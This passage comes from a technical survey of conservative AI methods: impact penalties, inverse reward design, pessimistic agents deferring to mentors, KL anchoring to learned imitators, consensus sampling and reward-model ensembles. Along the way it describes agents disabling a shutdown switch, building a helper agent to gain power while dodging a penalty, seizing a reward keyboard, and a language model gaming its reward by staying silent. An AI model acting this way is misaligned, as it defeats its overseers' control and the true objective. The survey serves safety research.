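The failures in Offset and Interference follow from the baselines. This version of relative reachability fails Offset because it uses the inaction baseline. It can pass if the number of steps doesn't matter ($\gamma=1$), since taking a vase off a belt is reversible and is then not penalized.

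Methods fail Correction for two different reasons. Escaping shutdown makes the auxiliary goals easier to achieve, so a method that penalizes only making them harder to achieve allows it. AUP without a simulator also penalizes making them easier, but it compares each action with only one step of inaction. After that step the robot could still disable the switch, so disabling it now seems to change very little. For an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, with $\gamma=0.996$, the penalty before scaling is 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. The starting-state variant fails similarly, because at the start the robot could still avoid shutdown.

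Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used stepwise inaction and an absolute value. The table is therefore evidence about those two choices, not about whether auxiliary goals are better than reachable states. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to pass Options, which suggests that actions that make one goal harder to achieve usually make others harder too. However, the worlds are tiny, and the planning robots had perfect simulators. In their own gridworld tests, Krakovna and colleagues also chose each penalty's weight by how well it scored on the true objective, which a designer wouldn't have.

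### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from uncertainty about the reward. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't think of lava, and the robot later meets some. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so the robot drives straight through it.

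The method treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain on a route. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts that result from following Alice's reward function in the environment she designed it for. The probability that her true weights are $w$ is then proportional to

$$P(w)\,\frac{e^{\,b\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)},$$

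where $P(w)$ is the prior probability, $b$ reflects how reliable a designer Alice is, and $Z(w)$ corrects for weights that make every route look good. The training environment has no lava, so the lava count is zero on every route and the lava weight has no effect on the fraction. Her reward function tells the robot a great deal about grass and nothing about lava.

The robot then samples several sets of weights and picks the route with the best worst case. Suppose each dirt square has a reward of −0.1, and the sampled lava weights are +1, 0 and −1. A direct route over two dirt squares and three lava squares has a total reward of 2.8, −0.2 or −3.2, depending on the sample. A detour over nine dirt squares always totals −0.9, so the robot takes the detour. If it had averaged over the samples, the lava route would have scored −0.2 and the robot would have taken it, so the uncertainty would have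 made no difference.

Worst-case planning depends on where each feature's zero is set. The paper covers this only in an appendix, but it matters a good deal here. Adding a constant to a feature for every option doesn't change which option is truly better, but it can change the worst case. If one of two options has all its features at zero, it is worth zero under every sample, and the robot will pick it unless the other option is better under *every* sample. The option with all its features at zero therefore becomes the default, and the designer has to choose which option that is.

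Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three such reference points. If the initial state's reward is set to zero, a very uncertain robot stays where it is, much as it would under an impact measure. If the reward for the average training features is set to zero, the robot tries to repeat what it would have experienced in training. The third option compares each route with all the other possible routes. The training features worked best in their tests, where the new maps resembled the old ones. This uncertainty-based method therefore contains an anchor. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), also lists baseline features as one way to compute the cautious policy. The same issue arises in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where a robot's prior holds that random changes are more likely bad than good, and someone has to decide what counts as a change.

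In the experiments, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a feature that identified lava. It did almost as well with only a linear reward fitted to 50 raw sensor readings. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, which left no category for anything new.

### When the other method's assumption fails

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice's reward function produces good behavior in the training environment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it therefore can't correct a mistake that already occurs in training. If the training rooms contained vases and Alice forgot to mention them, the robot would break some on its fastest route, and the method would count this as evidence that she doesn't mind. AUP would still penalize the breakage, because breaking vases makes any goal that involves them harder to achieve.

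AUP assumes that the robot can predict how its actions will affect the auxiliary goals. Unseen lava is off-distribution, so a value network might assign it the same values as dirt, making the penalty close to zero. With inverse reward design, the robot doesn't need to know what lava does, only that Alice's reward function was never tested on it. If the lava were instead a flower bed that soon grows back, even a perfect simulator might show almost no effect on the robot's future options, so AUP would let the robot drive over it. Under inverse reward design, the robot would avoid the flowers because they are new.

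The two methods could therefore complement each other, with AUP covering known consequences that the designer forgot and inverse reward design covering unfamiliar situations. Both also avoid good surprises. A robot using inverse reward design would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and AUP penalizes acquiring anything that makes many goals easier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer in such cases.

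### When doing nothing does harm

A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that if a method penalizes only decreases relative to inaction, a self-driving car on such a road can spill coffee on the seats without penalty, because a crash would have been worse.

With AUP's absolute value, causing damage can lower the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, one of which requires clean seats, and each has a value of 1 if the car does nothing and 10 if it steers. Steering changes the total by 18, and dividing by 2 gives a penalty of $9\lambda$. If the car spills coffee while it steers, and the second value is only 6, the penalty falls to $7\lambda$ because that value is closer to what it would be after the wreck. The scaling term makes this worse, since it is small exactly when inaction is disastrous.

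Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline has to be a safe policy, and that finding one for continuous control tasks is an open problem. Krakovna and colleagues disagree about the baseline's purpose. They use it to describe what happens by default, so that the robot isn't held responsible for harm it didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes it as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging performance. This is a reasonable way to define a side effect, but it doesn't help the car. A safe baseline such as "follow the road" would help, but the designers would then need a trusted driving policy and would lose the advantage of a reference policy that is always available.

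Even where inaction is safe, the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how harmful it is. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of its waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No value of $\lambda$ fixes this, because the controller shuts the plant down when $\lambda$ is high and still prefers the toxic reaction when it is lower.

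A more capable system might also get around the penalty. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews an argument that AUP measures only what the agent itself can achieve, so the agent could build a second one that gains power on its behalf while the first agent's abilities stay the same. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, but says it doesn't reliably prevent agents from seeking power.

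### Larger environments

Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, so it is feasible only in very small worlds. AUP needs just one value function per auxiliary goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The player earns points for building or removing certain cells. The side-effect score, which the player never sees, measures how much the player has disturbed fragile green patterns.

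They used a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned from random play to compress each view of the game into one number, and the goal was to make that number large. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, AUP did as follows:

| Task | Points | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | somewhat more | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | fewer | 63% |
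| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | about the same | about 75% |

These results are good for a goal unrelated to green cells, but they vary. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. The tests also used the same levels the players had trained on. Players trained with a simple penalty on distance from the starting state caused fewer side effects than those trained with AUP in two of the static tasks, but they usually earned no points when new cells appeared at random.

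If auxiliary goals work as guesses about the true reward, adding more of them should help, as it did in the gridworlds. In SafeLife, however, AUP did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one. Poorly trained value networks may be the cause, but the result doesn't support reading AUP as an uncertainty penalty.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that impact measures remain limited to fairly simple environments because they require the state of the world to be observable. The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, is also hard to set in practice. In SafeLife, $\lambda$ rose to 0.1 during training. A final value of 0.5 made the player more cautious, and at higher values the player stopped moving. The usual advice is to start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the safe range may be so narrow that a single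 reduction skips over it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply this kind of penalty to language-model agents and adjust its weight based on observed errors.

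## Agents with a mentor: worst-case world models and learned imitators

A car on a winding road can't safely do nothing, but it could hand control to a human driver. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent with this kind of fallback. The agent plans for the worst world it considers plausible, and it lets a trusted mentor act when the mentor seems likely to do much better. This approach has a safety guarantee if computing power is unlimited. Anchoring would instead keep the agent close to a learned imitation of the mentor, which can fail badly unless the imitation is itself pessimistic.

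### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a list of world models, possibly an infinite one. Each model is a program that predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, and each has a prior probability, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule. At every step the agent ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. These models form the plausible set $\mathcal M^\beta$. The agent then follows the plan with the best worst case,

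$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of plan $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is right, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are four models and two plans:

| World model | Probability | Value of a shortcut | Value of the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
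| 4 | 3% | 0 | 0.4 |

With $\beta=0.8$ only the first two models count, and the agent takes the shortcut because its worst case is 0.8, against 0.6 for the usual route. With $\beta=0.95$ the third model also counts, and the agent takes the usual route because its worst case is 0.5, against 0.1 for the shortcut. An agent that averaged over all four models would take the shortcut.

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples one world model and one mentor model according to their current probabilities, then computes the reward that mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses the next action whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

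### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as a chemical leak. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause $E$. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, as long as a program of limited complexity can detect it.

The proof uses a copy $\mu_E$ of the true world model $\mu$ that makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens, then predicts zero reward forever. The copy's prior probability is some fraction $c_E$ of $\mu$'s. Observations can't change that ratio before $E$ happens, because both models predict them equally well. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the copy in the plausible set, any plan that starts by causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses a different plan or defers to the mentor.

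What can go wrong is that an unlucky run of observations makes the true model look improbable, so that its doomsday copy drops out of the set. The chance of this is small, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world.

The required $\beta$ can be extremely close to 1. Suppose the true world has a prior of 1%, each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior, and the doomsday copy is 20 bits longer than the original. To keep the risk below 1%, $1-\beta$ has to be about one ten-billionth. A more complicated $E$ requires an even higher $\beta$, so no single setting covers every event. Letting the mentor act for a while first helps, because the observations usually raise the probability of the true model.

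The agent avoids new events whether they are good or bad. Some are unavoidable, such as the arrival of step 1,000,000. If the plausible set includes the doomsday copy for that event, every plan has a worst-case value of zero and the mentor takes over. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are never zero, so the reward then stays positive, which rules out the copy. The same mechanism limits the protection. If the mentor once causes a small leak and the reward stays positive, leaks are no longer new, and the agent may cause the next one.

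Pessimism might also help with a flawed proxy reward. Suppose operators enter the agent's reward on a keyboard. In one world model, reward measures how satisfied the operators are; in another, it is whatever number someone types. Both fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the keyboard. An agent that averages over world models might find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard to test which model is right. If both models are plausible, a pessimistic agent values the seizure at no more than the first model predicts, which is presumably little, since the operators would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter present this argument only as an informal motivation. As with inverse reward design, the right interpretation of the reward has to be among the hypotheses.

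### Doing at least as well as the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that even with pessimism this strong, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability that the agent asks for help goes to zero. Both results require the agent's lists to include the true world and the mentor's true policy.

The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However high $\beta$ is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

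Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people on realistic tasks, but their argument is informal. They reason that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. This argument uses $\beta=0.99$, but the safety guarantee may need a $\beta$ that differs from 1 by only one part in ten billion. Far fewer patterns are that certain, so an agent with a strong guarantee may have much less room to outperform people.

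The results also don't establish how long any of this takes. Cohen and Hutter point out that finite bounds on regret are impossible in fully general environments, because these can contain traps, which are mistakes the agent can't recover from.

### Why nobody can run this agent

Finding the plausible set means running many candidate programs on the entire history. Planning takes even more computation, because the algorithm in the paper's appendix enumerates every possible future up to a horizon that depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a precision of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions and two possible rewards per step, that makes about $10^{276}$ futures.

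More practical methods narrow the problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) replaces the worst-case calculation with a measure of familiarity. The agent follows its own algorithm near states where it has already asked the mentor, and asks for help elsewhere. The goal is for the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over its whole life. This is demanding, since an agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

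*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) drops the mentor and lets the agent abstain on unfamiliar inputs. This works for some problems with few input dimensions, but the bound on regret grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to start learning.

Other researchers keep the world models but use a small ensemble of them. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) forms a "pessimistic subset" from the $k$ models that predict the lowest values. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) averages over the ensemble, which can never be more pessimistic than taking its worst member. Neither ensemble inherits Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, which depends on including a model that fits all the data and predicts disaster after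 one particular new event. There is no particular reason to expect networks trained to fit the same data to include such a model.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Developers who anchor a language model would like its behavior to stay close to that of trustworthy people. They can't compute how likely a person is to write a given text, so they anchor the model to another model that has learned to predict what people write. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this substitution can remove most of the protection.

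KL divergence, unlike distance on a map, does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to an imitator that is close to the doctors it learned from, and still be far from the doctors. Suppose that doctors never prescribe drug C, and that an imitator trained on their records gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the doctors to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. Now suppose that a new policy prescribes C to 10% of patients and otherwise copies the imitator. The divergence from the new policy to the imitator is 0.14 nats, but the divergence from the new policy to the doctors is infinite, because the doctors never prescribe C.

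Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. It reduces the divergence from the people to the imitator, which becomes large if the imitator gives too little probability to things people do. Giving 1% to something they never do barely increases it. A careful imitator should keep some probability on C, because a limited set of records can't prove that doctors would never use it. A quantilizer built on a learned imitator has the same weakness.

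### A new event makes bad behavior cheap

Cohen and colleagues show how far this can go with an idealized imitator that considers every computable policy. A policy's prior probability halves with each extra bit in its program, and the imitator predicts by averaging the policies' predictions, giving more weight to policies that have predicted well so far. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

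The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any program that might describe the people. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event $E$ happens, and from then on searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible proxy reward and follows it.
2. The second program is longer by $\Delta$ bits. These describe the event, the reward and a target value for the search, plus a fixed amount of code.
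3. If $E$ has never happened before, both programs have made the same predictions. The second therefore still has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
4. This holds for every program, so when $E$ happens, the switching programs together have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.
5. From then on, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy $\pi^*$ gives it. The logarithm of the density ratio is never more than $\Delta$ bits, and so

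$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\text{imitator})\le\Delta\ln 2\ \text{nats}.$$

The bound covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime, however many actions that includes. The agent can copy the imitator, which adds no KL divergence, until a suitable event occurs, and then use its KL budget. The bound holds even though the people in the data would never behave like $\pi^*$.

The switching program, like the doomsday copy in Cohen and Hutter's proof, matches the data perfectly until $E$ and then does something drastic. The doomsday copy makes the pessimistic agent cautious because that agent plans for its worst model. The imitator instead averages over its models, so switching programs lead it to assign probability to behavior that no person would show.

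The size of $\Delta$ determines how worrying this is. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part small, since it only has to implement a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But even very compact code for that would probably take hundreds of bits, and a total budget of 20 nats is only about 29 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such a tight budget fails, only that a budget larger than $\Delta$ doesn't rule out near-optimal behavior, however long the agent runs. A per-token limit can let the total exceed $\Delta$ quickly. At 0.1 nats per token, the total is 1,000 nats after 10,000 tokens.

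### Why more data barely helps

More training data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but the bound doesn't depend directly on the amount of data. More data only means that more of the simple events have already happened. After 900,000 steps, the arrival of step 1,000,000 is still unprecedented and very easy to describe. After 900 million steps, the arrival of step 1,000,000,000 is also unprecedented, and its description is only slightly longer.

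Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the budget at which the guarantee breaks down rises extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### Total variation does worse

Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting the total variation distance instead of the KL divergence is worse, even with a perfect copy of the trusted people. Under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected proxy reward become more likely than under the reference policy.

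Suppose drug C has the highest proxy reward and the doctors never prescribe it. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets the new policy give C to 10% of patients. Applied to an agent's whole life, the same limit allows a 10% chance of following the reward-maximizing plan from beginning to end. If the limit is there because maximizing the proxy is dangerous, this is the plan it should prevent. Requiring a finite KL divergence from the doctors themselves would rule out C.

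### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The base version, trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines in a conversation and served as the reference policy for the teacher. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning. For each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

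Most developers apply a fixed penalty per unit of KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues had trouble tuning one. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent that kept the teacher from learning at all. They instead built a network whose total KL divergence over an episode can't exceed a set budget of 10 or 20 nats. They kept three training runs for each budget and discarded a fourth run at 10 nats whose teacher had earned much less reward.

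With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the episode. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't change the spacing or completely silence the student, but it used nearly the whole budget moving in that direction.

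Staying silent adds little KL divergence because a language model continues patterns. Suppose the first empty line has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 10, and each later one 99%. The first two together add 9.2 nats, and the next hundred add 1 nat in total. In the experiment, too, the first few empty responses accounted for a large share of the KL divergence.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred the first teacher to the second:

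| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 20 against the base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| Budget 10 against the base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| Budget 20 against budget 10 | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The margins of error are about 5 percentage points or less. Reinforcement learning thus made the teacher worse, and more so with a larger budget.

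### What a budget of 10 nats permits

If a policy always does something that the reference policy does with probability $p$, its KL divergence from the reference is $\ln(1/p)$ nats. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, a limit of 10 nats lets a policy always do something the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. A limit of 20 nats lets it always do something the reference does once in 485 million.

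Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, though this is a guess, since nobody counted. If they are right, the teacher stayed within 10 nats of the model but was more than 10 nats from the people who produced the data. Web text also contains worksheets and forms with blank lines, which may have given the model some precedent for empty turns.

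The total KL divergence matters more than the average per token. When Cohen and colleagues continued training with episodes of 512 tokens and the same total budgets, the average per token halved. Empty responses stayed about equally frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Once the teacher had used part of its budget to start the pattern, it had more time to continue it. Behavior can therefore change completely even when the KL divergence per token is low.

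The experiment doesn't test the whole theory. In the proof, the reward-seeking policy incurs only a small penalty because "search for whatever earns the most reward" is a short program, even if the resulting behavior is intricate. Silence, the behavior in the experiment, is itself simple and happened to earn high reward. The experiment also didn't make the teacher wait for an unprecedented event. It supports the narrower claim that optimization can amplify simple behavior when a learned imitator gives it too much probability.

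### Anchoring to a pessimistic imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a repair. Its imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates. A model belongs to the set if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of all the models ranked at least as high, itself included. The imitator takes each action with the *lowest* probability that any model in the set assigns to that action. These minima usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

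Suppose three models of a doctor are plausible:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Ask the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| Model 3 | 85% | 5% | 10% | – |
| Average of the three | 85% | 11.7% | 3.3% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 80% | 5% | 0% | 15% |

The average gives drug C some probability, which reinforcement learning could exploit. Taking the minimum prevents this, because C gets zero probability if even one plausible model rules it out.

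Cohen and colleagues' theorem about this anchor has a one-line proof. If the true model of the person is in the plausible set, the minimum can't exceed the person's real probability for any action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger density ratio, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator})\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{person}).$$

As long as the true model stays in the set of models the imitator considers, any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the actual person. If $w$ is the prior probability of the true model, it stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. With a prior of 1% and $\alpha=0.0001$, that is at least 99%. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Anchoring still limits the policy, but the anchor now includes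 a penalty for uncertainty.

### What the repair costs

The first drawback is that the policy has to ask the person to make some decisions. In the doctor example, a policy that never asks uses at least $\ln(1/0.85)=0.16$ nats per decision just because the models disagree. Over 256 decisions, that comes to 42 nats, more than twice the larger budget in the Mixtral experiment.

The requests do become rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove for their imitator that

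$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink. But the bound on the sum is very large, about $5\times10^{15}$ with two actions and the same $w$ and $\alpha$ as before.

In a toy example, an imitator learned to send restaurant requirements for three fussy clients of a travel agency, choosing among about half a million models of the employee who normally did this. No client quit in any of 20 runs, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or with roughly 4% of the clients' requests. That is far fewer than the roughly $10^{50}$ times the theorem would have allowed with equal priors for all the models. The example was favorable, however, because the true model was among the candidates and the clients' wishes never changed.

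The guarantee also requires the list to include the true model, which is unrealistic when the model is of a human being. It requires a good choice of $\alpha$ too, and that depends on an unknown prior. Like a quantilizer's guarantee, it offers little protection against terrible things that people rarely do.

Finally, staying close to a human mentor's behavior limits what the agent can achieve. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin, an agent that stays within 10 nats of the mentor over a million flips can choose heads at most about 50.2% of the time, even though heads is plainly better and harmless. Cohen and colleagues concede that their method aims at decent superhuman performance rather than the best possible.

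In the LessWrong thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. The response was that rewards can be extrapolated further, since a person can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to imagine taking the steps that led to it. That seems right, but only where the reward can be trusted in unfamiliar situations.

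### Consensus sampling

The pessimistic imitator is as intractable as the pessimistic agent, and Cohen and colleagues call it an open question how to approximate it. The closest workable relative doesn't involve reinforcement learning. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are supposed to be safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

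$$\frac{\text{average of the }s\text{ lowest probabilities for this answer}}{\text{average of all }k\text{ probabilities}}.$$

The algorithm abstains after $R$ rejections. Suppose there are three models and $s=2$. If the models give an answer probabilities of 2, 1.8 and 1.6 in a million, the algorithm accepts it 94% of the time. If one model gives it a probability of 100 in a million and the other two each give it 0.01 in a million, the algorithm accepts it 0.03% of the time. With $s=1$, the numerator is the lowest probability, as in the pessimistic imitator.

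The chance of a harmful answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models, whatever the other models do. If $R=4$ and each of those $s$ models gives a harmful answer once in a million, the limit is four in a million.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on image generation with 30 prompts. One of three sources invisibly embedded a credit card number in its images, so choosing a source at random would give a compromised image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with $R=1$ to zero with $R=4$. They call the test a sanity check. It was easy because the compromised source gave its own image a probability of 1 and the two honest sources were the same model.

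On long texts, even harmless language models may spread their probability over quite different wordings. The overlap between the models can shrink exponentially with length, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain. It is better suited to short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions. An ensemble might also serve as a rough substitute for the plausible set in the pessimistic imitator. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis about the person.

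## Reward models for language models: ensembles and the KL penalty

Developers of language models can use both penalties at once, anchoring the model to its earlier version with a KL penalty and using an ensemble of reward models to estimate uncertainty. Experiments since 2022 suggest that combining several reward models can cancel a mistake that only one of them makes, while the KL penalty limits the damage from mistakes they all make.

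### From preferences to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with preference data. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model $r$ to many such choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which puts the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

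If $y_1$ scores one point higher, the probability is 73%; if it scores three points higher, 95%.

The developers then train the language model to maximize its score minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the anchored objective again. They usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty, while many other safeguards have been adopted and later dropped.

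### How the true reward rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimization requires the true reward, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

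The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the optimization method and the reward model. Best-of-$n$ sampling loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the first formula, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results for up to 1,000 samples (6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (10 nats). Larger reward models and more preference data improved gold scores.

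In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty. A heavier penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same as without a penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Penalized policies also reached higher proxy scores at the same KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds, anchoring limits how far the policy moves from the reference but doesn't improve the gold score it achieves at a given distance.

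### How much KL divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, no policy can beat the reference by more than

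$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit resembles Mroueh's for best-of-$n$. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about other answers, so it can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$.

With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ of one in a thousand, the second limit is 6.4 nats. Ten times as much data raises it by only 2.3 nats. In this model, a KL budget beyond the limit can raise the proxy reward but not the highest achievable true reward. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The prediction explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

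Unlike a fixed anchoring penalty, a budget chosen by this rule would loosen with more data, though very slowly. But 6.4 nats isn't a practical setting, because the figure comes from a theoretical model in which comparing two answers reveals nothing about any third, and real reward models generalize.

### Three ways to combine reward models

Ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one:

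- the mean;
- the minimum, or worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus $\kappa$ times the variance of the scores, or uncertainty-weighted optimization.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance. Suppose five reward models score two answers:

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
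|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 1.86 |
| Answer B | 1.0, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 6.0 | 2.50 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

B wins under the mean because of a single score of 6, while A wins under the other rules. The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so $\kappa$ would have to be halved to keep the same balance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three of Coste and colleagues' rules are limits or approximations of a single formula.

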